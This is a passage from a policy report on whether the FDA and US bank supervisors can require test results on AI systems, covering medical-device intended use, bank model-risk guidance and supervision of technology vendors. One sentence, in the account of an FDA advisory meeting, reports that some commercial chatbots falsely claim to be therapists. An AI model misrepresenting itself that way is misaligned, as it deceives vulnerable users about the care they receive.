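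The device maker lacks details of the pre-training data and may not know when the developer has changed the model. The FDA treats this much like other off-the-shelf software in a device, where the device maker gives up some control but remains responsible for safety. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, which device makers could then refer to with the developer's permission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device.

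In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the FDA's files on drug ingredients. A gel capsule maker can tell the agency how it makes its capsules without telling the drug companies that buy them. The capsule maker has a reason to cooperate because it wants to sell to drug companies, but an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users may find device makers too small a market to justify the effort.

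In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

A company that offers a chatbot to treat depression has stated a medical purpose. The decision-support exclusion does not apply because the user is the patient, and the company offering the chatbot has to submit the evidence. If it called the same chatbot a companion for stressful days, it could argue that it was selling wellness software. The FDA could disregard that description if, for example, the company had designed the chatbot to deliver a course of therapy to people who screened positive for depression.

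A company that is open about treating patients can be at a disadvantage, because general chatbots can have similar conversations without FDA review. Woebot Health, which had spent years developing a therapy chatbot, shut down its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

### Whether use by millions shows intent

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI knows about this use, but lawyers disagree over whether that knowledge shows intent.

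Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that a general-purpose chatbot can become a medical device. They note that the FDA may consider a product's actual use and design as well as its marketing. People will predictably use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish, and a wrong reassurance could delay their treatment. Martin and Peile say that if OpenAI leaves out safeguards against such use, that is a design choice that makes diagnosis part of the product's intended use.

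Research on mental health supports their factual premise. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) conclude that language models regularly function as mental health tools in everyday use, which complicates the traditional notion of intended use. Patient advocate Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health.

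Martin and Peile's argument is weakest where it infers intention from a missing safeguard. Search engine companies also know that people use their products to look up symptoms, and they allow it. If knowing about a use and failing to prevent it were enough, a search engine, an encyclopedia and perhaps every general-purpose AI model would be medical devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers, asked the FDA in October 2026 not to use the word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition.

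An older case also favors the companies. The law defines drugs by intended use, much as it does devices. In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's refusal to regulate cigarettes as drugs. It reasoned that, without medical claims by the seller, consumers' use could establish intent only if they used the product nearly exclusively for a medical purpose. The FDA later tried to regulate tobacco, partly because manufacturers knew why people smoked. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that attempt in 2000 on other grounds, without deciding whether intent requires a claim.

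ChatGPT would fall far short of the 1980 standard, since OpenAI reported in January 2026 that a little over 5% of messages to it were about health care. ChatGPT Health is more likely to meet it because nearly all its use concerns health, although planning meals or preparing questions for a doctor is not diagnosis. The argument that actual use makes a product a medical device is therefore fairly strong for a dedicated health product and weak for a general chatbot.

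Section 520(o) also reduces the risk that every general-purpose tool would be regulated as a device. When a product has several functions, the section allows the FDA to regulate only those that meet the definition of a device. A chatbot's medical advice could be a device function while its help with poetry and programming remained outside the FDA's authority. But that line would be hard to draw in practice, because one model produces all of these answers and an update could change any of them.

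Martin and Peile also say the FDA should be obligated to act, but courts are unlikely to force it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. A patient who thinks a chatbot is an illegal device therefore has little chance of forcing the agency to treat it as one.

### What the FDA's advisers said

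The FDA has twice asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI. The committee's advice does not bind the agency.

At the first meeting, in November 2024, members disagreed about who should be accountable for generative AI devices. RAPS reported that some argued responsibility might belong to manufacturers or to the health systems that use the devices. It also reported that some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo warned that a humanlike manner gives users the impression that a device is really intelligent, whether or not it is.

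The disagreement continued after the meeting. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told the FDA that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

The second meeting, on November 6, 2025, covered mental health devices. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members saw significant promise for psychiatric patients but emphasized how easily AI output can influence people and how hard it is to monitor risks such as suicidal thoughts. They also raised concerns about the effects of long-term use.

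According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University nonetheless raised them, citing a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health. He also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The meeting concentrated on products that companies would submit to the FDA, but much of the public's use involves other products.

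The August 2026 discussion paper took up some of the same problems. Reviewers can test conventional software on a representative sample of inputs. For example, a symptom checker with 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million (2^20) possible sets of answers. But people can phrase a free-text question in practically unlimited ways. The FDA therefore floated a "competency" assessment, inspired by how doctors qualify, that would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

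The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. That would be risky if the monitoring relied on the current system of harm reports, which rarely captures a wrong prediction. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments. The paper set no policy, and according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it does not address whether its ideas fit within existing legal authority.

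### The one cleared device that its maker says uses a language model

On June 25, 2026, the start-up UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Its app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA (2025) had cleared an UpDoc insulin app on December 23, 2025, through the 510(k) route, by comparing it with an older insulin-dose calculator called d-Nav.

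A clinician first sets the patient's treatment plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient can then report blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, or enter the data manually. A separate part of the software calculates the dose from the clinician's rules. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and directs the patient to seek medical attention.

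UpDoc submitted software and cybersecurity tests, along with studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. It did no clinical testing for the submission. UpDoc appears to have developed from a voice-based insulin assistant that Stanford researchers had tested in a randomized trial, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). That trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the models UpDoc reportedly used later.

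This evidence is reasonable for a dose calculator but reveals little about how well the app handles conversation. Suppose a patient with a target range of 80 to 130 says their blood sugar is 115, and the app records 150. The calculator could then correctly apply its rules to the wrong number. By default, it limits each adjustment to 20%, so a dose of 20 units could rise to at most 24. That limit and the use of averages for some adjustments would reduce the danger from a single mistake. However, the FDA's public documents give no figure for how often the app records spoken readings correctly.

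The FDA also authorized a plan for future changes, such as adding new languages and insulin products. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires every change under the plan to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The listed changes do not include replacing the language model.

Neither document mentions a language model. In September 2026, a Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had still not authorized any device with generative AI. One possible explanation, which Innolitics had noted in June, is that UpDoc's announcement might concern a newer version of the app. A likelier one is that the FDA counts a device as generative AI only when the technology is integral to its output or function. In UpDoc's app, conventional software calculates the dose, and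 patients can enter their data without the chat.

In March 2026, RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with reviewers but does not allow the company to sell it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Limbic, which uses a generative AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy by phone, joined an FDA pilot that exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data on real patients.

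### Why a submission leaves out dangerous capabilities

If a company submitted a therapy chatbot, the FDA could ask whether it relieved depression, recognized a suicidal patient and avoided encouraging self-harm. These questions concern whether the product is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA would have no good basis for requiring a test of whether the underlying model could help someone culture a dangerous virus, because that has no bearing on how well the chatbot treats depression.

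Section 520(o) further limits the FDA when a product has several functions. Reviewers may consider how a non-medical function affects the medical one, but they may not regulate the non-medical function itself as a device. They could ask whether a model's web browsing exposes a patient to false medical advice, but not how good the model is at hacking.

The FDA could still receive some evidence about dangerous capabilities through the proposed files on foundation models. Developers could submit model cards, and some already publish results of biological and cyber evaluations in similar documents. But filing would be voluntary, and a developer could leave those results out without penalty. Even then, the FDA could authorize a device built on the developer's model if the device maker had shown that the device worked.

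## Bank supervisors and the testing of models

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can usually stay outside the FDA's authority by not intending the chatbot for medical use. Intended use matters much less in banking because the law covers the bank itself. A supervisor can therefore inspect any software the bank uses, including a chatbot whose developer never intended it for banks.

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, supervises national banks, which have federal charters. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks whose deposits it insures. State agencies also examine the banks they charter.

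### What examiners can ask for

Bank supervisors can legally see test results through their power to examine banks. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, OCC examiners can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have similar powers. Supervisors generally conduct a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, but they can wait up to 18 months if the bank is in good condition and has less than $3 billion in assets, as is true of most US banks. Examiners don't need evidence of a problem. They can also ask follow-up questions immediately, whereas NHTSA has to send a carmaker another letter.

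Examiners reviewing a bank's models might start with its inventory, a list of the models it uses. They choose a few models, read the documentation and test results, and interview the people who built and checked them. If a test is missing or unconvincing, they can press the bank to run a new one.

When examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that the bank has to fix it. For the worst problems, section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the agencies impose civil penalties and order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Before adjustments for inflation, the maximum penalties range from $5,000 a day for a simple violation to $1 million a day for knowing misconduct that causes substantial losses. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

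No general law requires a bank to test its models, although some rules cover particular kinds. In 2024, for example, six agencies adopted a rule requiring mortgage lenders to have controls on software that estimates home values, including tests of a random sample of the estimates. Banks test most other models largely because they know that examiners will ask for the results, and they learn from guidance what examiners look for.

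### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their main guidance on model risk management, meaning how a bank tests, approves, monitors and documents the models it relies on, in April 2011. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition was broad enough to include a simple spreadsheet. It also covered methods that relied on experts' opinions, as long as they produced a number.

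The agencies wanted "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These people need competence, influence and the right incentives. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching a new credit model has a reason to overlook its faults, and a junior analyst who spots them may be unable to delay the launch.

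Much of this challenge happens in validation, the assessment of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The guidance divided validation into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns whether the design makes sense. A validator might ask why a credit model ignores applicants' existing debts, or whether its data come only from years of low unemployment.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened, such as predicted and actual defaults.
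- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and the economy change.

Under the guidance known as SR 11-7, banks were to review each model at least once a year. They had good reason to treat the guidance as binding, since their examiners worked from it. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Government Accountability Office concluded SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Davis Polk, many in the industry saw the guidance as too prescriptive, yet unclear in key areas. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year.

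### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve published the new text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (SR 26-2), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is less demanding in several other respects.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
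|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory to turn data into estimates | Only a "complex" one; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
| Which banks | All sizes at the OCC and Federal Reserve | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Left out |

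The new definition of a model still covers a statistical formula that estimates each borrower's chance of default. It excludes a spreadsheet that multiplies loan balances by a fixed interest rate, as well as software that blocks a card after three foreign purchases in an hour.

The $30 billion figure is not a strict limit, and the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. Large banks can do less for models that matter little, sometimes only keeping track of them in case they become important. The agencies also accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank compensates, for example by limiting the model's use.

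The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Rules that each agency adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. A footnote in SR 26-2 preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore still fault a bank for making billions of dollars of loans with a model that nobody has checked.

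In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (which can take actions such as sending a payment) on the grounds that these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Other AI, such as a machine-learning model that flags suspicious card payments, is still covered if it meets the guidance's definition of a model.

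If a bank stops scoring its borrowers with a statistical formula and uses a language model instead, the guidance no longer applies, even though the loans and possible losses are the same and the new system is harder to explain.

A bank that buys a model may not get the code or the data behind it. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to validate the model, learn how the vendor designed it and compare its output with real results. If the vendor customizes the model, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments as part of validation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell, also a law firm, calls the expectations for vendor models streamlined.

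The OCC also withdrew the more detailed instructions in its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. A separate 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering was withdrawn too, and Orrick notes that the agencies did not replace its specific clarifications, such as those on duplicate testing.

### Comparing predicted and actual defaults

Suppose a bank applies outcomes analysis to a credit model that predicted 2% of 10,000 loans, or 200, would default within a year. If 260 default, the bank needs to know whether the extra 60 are due to chance or a fault in the model.

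If each loan defaults independently of the others, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

Here n is the number of loans and p is the predicted default rate. The 60 extra defaults equal about 4.3 standard deviations (60 ÷ 14). If the model were right, a result at least this bad would happen about once in 40,000 times.

Loans are not really independent, though. When a large employer closes or interest rates rise, many borrowers get into trouble at once. If ρ is the correlation between the defaults of any two loans, the standard deviation becomes

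√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If the correlation between defaults is only 0.001, the standard deviation rises from 14 to about 46, and the 60 extra defaults are just 1.3 standard deviations. A bad year for the economy could explain all of them, so the bank cannot conclude from the total alone that the model is wrong.

The bank would first check its data. If the developers counted a loan as a default once it was 90 days overdue and the bank's records use 60 days, the comparison is meaningless. The bank would then break the loans into groups. The last column below again assumes that loans default independently.

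| How the borrower applied | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a branch | 6,000 | 90 (1.5%) | 95 | 0.5 |
| Online | 3,000 | 75 (2.5%) | 80 | 0.6 |
| Through a broker | 1,000 | 35 (3.5%) | 85 | 8.6 |

Broker loans account for 50 of the 60 extra defaults. A recession would probably have hurt all three groups, so the validators would look for a cause specific to the brokers. Perhaps the brokers overstated applicants' incomes, or began to send riskier customers than those in the developers' data.

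While the bank investigates, it can add an overlay, a manual adjustment that raises the model's estimate for broker loans from 3.5% to, say, 8.5%. If the model still ranks borrowers correctly and only the level is wrong, the bank can recalibrate it. If the model misses something important about these borrowers, the bank may have to rebuild it. The bank could also stop using the model for broker loans. The lending department may resist because it would lose sales, and the validators then need enough influence to win the argument.

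The bank had to wait a year for this result. Monitoring can provide an earlier warning, for example if an unusual number of borrowers miss their first payment.

### Why a loan memo is harder to check

Suppose the same bank uses a language model to draft loan memos, in which staff explain to a credit committee why the bank should lend to a company. A memo contains no single prediction that the bank can later compare with what happened, and whether the borrower repays does not establish how good the memo was.

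The bank can still test the drafts. If staff compare 200 memos with the borrowers' accounts and find a wrong figure in 12, the error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 10%. But this check would miss a memo with correct figures that omits a lawsuit that could bankrupt the borrower. Experienced lenders would have to read the underlying files to catch that, and they may disagree about which omissions matter. The bank also needs to know how often its staff notice the errors before a memo reaches the committee.

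The results can quickly go out of date. The language model may write a different memo from the same documents tomorrow, and its developer may update it next month. The bank would have to repeat its tests after each significant update, which it may not hear about.

Even without the footnote on generative AI, the memo tool would probably fall outside SR 26-2, because it produces text rather than quantitative estimates. Examiners can still ask to see all these tests, because their power to examine does not depend on what the guidance covers.

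### When a badly tested model is "unsafe or unsound"

The power that SR 26-2 preserves became narrower on November 2, 2026, when the OCC and FDIC's rule *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) took effect. Under the rule, a practice is unsafe or unsound if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and, if continued, would likely do material harm to the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). A practice that has already done such harm can also qualify.

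For decades, the agencies had used a wider definition that required only that the possible consequences include an abnormal risk of loss or damage. When the OCC and the FDIC proposed the change, they stressed that "likely" meant more than possible, and that a risk of minor harm would not be enough even if the harm was imminent, Banking Dive reported.

In the default example, suppose the 10,000 loans are for $20,000 each and the bank loses half the money on each default. The 60 extra defaults would cost it $600,000. For a bank with $40 billion in assets, that is 0.0015% of assets and surely not material. If the same error affected $20 billion of similar loans, the extra loss would be $60 million, and the bank and its examiners could reasonably disagree about whether that was material.

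The rule also sets standards for when examiners may issue a matter requiring attention. The OCC (2026) describes the rule as giving priority to material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. That priority makes sense if examiners have been spending their time on badly formatted reports, but a missing validation report also concerns process and documentation, and it can be the only warning that a model is faulty before it causes losses.

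The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). A large bank is therefore likely to face a similar threshold whichever federal agency examines it.

### AI questions in routine examinations

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, but examiners were asking about it within weeks. In June 2026, The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map out how they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. One source said AI came up in every examination.

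The agencies were not yet telling banks what to do, but their examiners asked what data an AI system could reach and whether it could infer customer information it was not permitted to have. They asked whether the bank had a "kill switch" to shut the system down, and who had the authority to use it. They also asked how the bank checked its vendors and the vendors' subcontractors, and whether it could leave a vendor after a safety breach.

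By October, three US regulators were asking banks about their use of more advanced models, according to Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack or failure.

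Most of these questions are about controls. A bank could describe its kill switch in detail without ever testing it. Examiners can ask for proof, such as the date of the last drill and how long the shutdown took, but the news reports do not show how often they do so.

Some of the questions supervisors can ask banks relate closely to the dangers of frontier models. US regulators have been trying to assess how banks are coping with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. An examiner can ask a bank whether its defenses would withstand an attack by someone using such a model, and what tests support the answer. But the bank has the results of Anthropic's own tests only if Anthropic has shared them, and the supervisors' power to examine vendors directly raises separate legal issues.

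### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the current administration's name for AI. The framework covers ordinary bank activities, including lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC considers it most applicable to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers other AI systems. The OCC drafted it with AI's help, and a human reviewed and approved the text.

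The framework has 16 components, including testing, model risk and vendors. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes what the OCC suggests:

- On testing, the range, rigor, frequency and independence may depend on how material the use is.
- On model risk, some existing principles may help with developing, validating and monitoring AI. A bank may adapt them to how serious a failure would be, how fast the system changes, how much its output varies and how far the bank relies on models that someone else keeps updating.
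- On vendors, a bank may look again at privacy when it changes its provider or model, and may report internally on concentrations, such as dependence on one supplier.

The OCC groups vendor risk with testing, documentation and audit under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work. This suits language models because a test the bank ran in March may be poor evidence of how the version its vendor supplies in June behaves. The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A payment agent that is right 99.9% of the time still makes 1,000 mistakes in a million payments, and one of those mistakes could be very large.

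The OCC's approach to risk suits agents better than the one in SR 26-2. The OCC suggests classifying a system by its possible consequences, how much it can do on its own and how closely people supervise it, instead of by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts, but under SR 26-2 the simple agent's fixed rules would not count as a model.

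The framework is much less precise about how to test. Its suggestions mostly describe what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC sets no pass mark. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster still considers it a useful guide to what OCC examiners may consider. Banks' lawyers have good reason to take it into account before an examination, so it will probably influence banks much as the older guidance did.

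### The state guide and a missing request for information

Seven weeks earlier, in September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide for state examiners. It lists questions they may ask about AI, documents they may request and tiers for sorting uses by risk. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

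Most of these banks are small, so the state guide is useful to thousands of banks below the $30 billion figure in SR 26-2. A small bank is more likely to buy its AI than to build it, and may have nobody on staff who can test it properly. A list of documents at least helps it decide what to ask the vendor for before signing a contract.

In April, the three federal agencies also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request asks the public for views and evidence but creates no duties. It was still a plan in June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Davis Polk expected future guidance to set out principles for managing the risks of AI models. Without the request, the agencies have less public evidence for such guidance, and banks have no formal opportunity to say which tests they find useful.

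### What examiners find stays secret

The public learns very little about what examiners find. The Freedom of Information Act exempts bank examination records from disclosure. A bank may not publish its own examination report either, because the agencies' rules treat it as government property. The agencies publish final enforcement orders under section 8, but not ordinary matters requiring attention. In a story carried by The Daily Record, Reuters cited three people for its account of the June questions, none of whom would be named because the discussions were private.

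Some secrecy is justified because customers who learned that examiners doubted a bank's loan models might withdraw their money, and a fixable problem could become a bank run. Confidentiality also makes banks more willing to be candid. Congress has helped by letting banks show privileged documents to supervisors without giving up the privilege.

Because bank supervisors keep their findings confidential, nobody outside the agencies can tell how well banks test AI. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports and the FDA publishes summaries of devices, but there is no comparable public record of bank models. The agencies could publish totals, such as how many banks use language models in lending and how many have tested them, without naming any bank. In October 2026, lawmakers challenged this secrecy with a bill, prompted by the Jeffrey Epstein case rather than by AI, that would push regulators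 to disclose investigations of banks (Ennis, 2026, *Epstein bill would push regulators to disclose bank probes*).

### The dispute over flexibility

The agencies and many banks think supervision had become too rigid. The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and fit examinations to each bank's risks. Before the change, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), whose members include the largest retail banks, told the White House's science office that a lack of regulatory clarity was creating barriers to AI. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks the lack of specific rules is manageable. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

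The American Banker article partly agrees with this argument. It says the OCC was right to remove the 2011 guidance because it did not fit language models, and applying it rigidly was slowing careful use of them. But it says removing the guidance without a replacement is risky, because examiners will still ask each bank how it tests and challenges its generative AI. The OCC's November framework has since addressed some of this criticism, though each bank must still work out what counts as enough testing.

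In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks for AI and that the agencies should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, is more worried about enforcement. In February 2026, she and four other senators urged the OCC and the FDIC to withdraw their proposed definition of unsafe or unsound practices, arguing that it would limit action against banks that take excessive risks (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In a June letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Warren added that the government had slashed the number of bank examiners just as models such as Mythos could help criminals find security flaws (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber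 Risks*, she asked the agencies in October to scrap the policies that make it harder to criticize banks and escalate that criticism, arguing that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

State attorneys general want Congress to act as well. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

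The agencies are right that the 2011 methods do not suit a tool that drafts memos, and a bank gains nothing from putting such a tool through an annual review designed for credit scores. Warren's objection is harder to answer. Cyberattacks and agent failures can do great damage quickly, with no slow rise in losses to alert examiners beforehand. Under the new rule, examiners who find that a bank has never tested its payment agent may have to show that material financial harm is likely without the test results that would have shown whether it is.

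Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026) reports that Warren will probably chair the Senate Banking Committee. As chair, she could hold hearings and demand explanations from the agencies, but Congress would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto to overturn the rule.

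## Examining the technology companies that serve banks

When a bank hires another company to process payments or store records, the bank's federal supervisor can examine that company's work directly. AI developers already sell models to banks, so this may be the existing federal power that comes closest to covering frontier developers.

The Bank Service Company Act gives bank supervisors the power to examine the work that technology companies do for banks. Section 1867(c) of title 12 of the U.S. Code applies whenever a bank "causes to be performed for itself, by contract or otherwise" a service that the Act authorizes. The supervisor can then regulate and examine the work "to the same extent as if" the bank were doing it on its own premises, even if the company doing it is not a bank.

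### Which services count

*The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* (Cunningham, 2024), a Duke Law Journal note, describes the law as a little-studied antitrust statute. Congress passed it in 1962, when small banks were setting up joint ventures to sort checks and do other clerical work cheaply enough to compete with large banks. These ventures generally could not refuse to serve a bank that competed with their owners.

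At first, a bank had to obtain assurances that its supervisor could examine the provider. Congress changed this in 1978, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Since then, the bank has only had to notify its supervisor within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

The list of services in the U.S. Code still reflects the banking of 1962, starting with sorting checks and posting interest and ending with "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A later section adds any service, except taking deposits, that the Federal Reserve's rules allowed bank holding companies to offer just before November 12, 1999. Those rules covered the processing of financial, banking and economic data, including software and databases.

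A model that scores loan applications does statistical work for the bank, and one that drafts customer letters does clerical work. A coding assistant for the bank's programmers is harder to classify. Supervisors could cite the 1999 rules on software, but the assistant only helps write the program that the bank then uses to process its data.

Cunningham says the Act helps regulators guard against the risks of outsourcing, including AI, but concludes that Congress should revise the Act's scope and enforcement powers. Richards, who managed the Federal Reserve Board's program for supervising banks' information technology in the late 1990s, is warier of using the Act on technology companies. In *Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*, Richards warns that enthusiastic use of it could extend bank supervision deep into the technology industry without clear goals or accountability.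 Both want Congress to clarify the law, which suggests that supervisors would take a legal risk by relying on its broadest reading.

### How agencies choose whom to examine

Supervisors examine only some of the companies the Act covers. Federal Regulatory Agencies' *Implementation of Interagency Programs for the Supervision of Technology Service Providers* (2012) sets out how the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC were to divide the work.

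If an agency found a provider that might need regular supervision, it could start with a discovery review of the company and the risk it posed to its client banks. The agencies gave each provider they decided to supervise a risk ranking of A, B or C, which meant a full examination at least every 24, 36 or 48 months respectively, with a lighter review in between. A national program covered the largest companies, such as those running essential systems for many banks under different supervisors.

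Richards reports that federal examinations came to cover more than 200 technology vendors. The national program covered about 12 to 20 companies at a time, but the agencies never published the list. They restructured and renamed the program in 2018.

The examiners sent the company a letter at least four weeks before a visit, listing what they wanted to see. On site, they assessed its management, internal audits and controls, and any problems its client banks had reported. The agencies could also review software that many banks used, such as products for retail credit or for detecting money laundering. They kept those reviews internal and did not give copies to the software's maker or the banks.

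This schedule is slow for AI. A developer that released a major new version every four months would release six during even the shortest examination cycle. Examiners could ask for test results between visits, but they would need enough specialists to read them. Richards estimates that only about 600 of some 10,000 federal bank examiners specialize in information technology. Richards also recalls, with "only a slight exaggeration", examiners with dated skills visiting global technology companies to tell them how often to change passwords.

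### Who sees the report, and what happens to a bad provider

An examination ends with a report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The agencies give the report to the provider and keep a confidential section for themselves. According to *ROE Distribution*, a document from the council that coordinates federal bank examinations (FFIEC), client banks automatically receive the open section if the rating is 4 or 5. Otherwise, they must request it and prove they had a contract with the provider on the examination date.

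A bank that is still deciding whether to hire the provider therefore can't see the report. The provider's existing clients aren't allowed to tell the bank what the report contains either, because unauthorized disclosure can bring criminal penalties.

The reports may also reach client banks too late. According to Richards, the FDIC's inspector general found in 2023 that distribution could take up to six months and that the reports were often outdated by the time they arrived. Cunningham argues that the agencies could make the system more transparent without a change in the law. They could start by letting banks see a provider's report before signing a contract.

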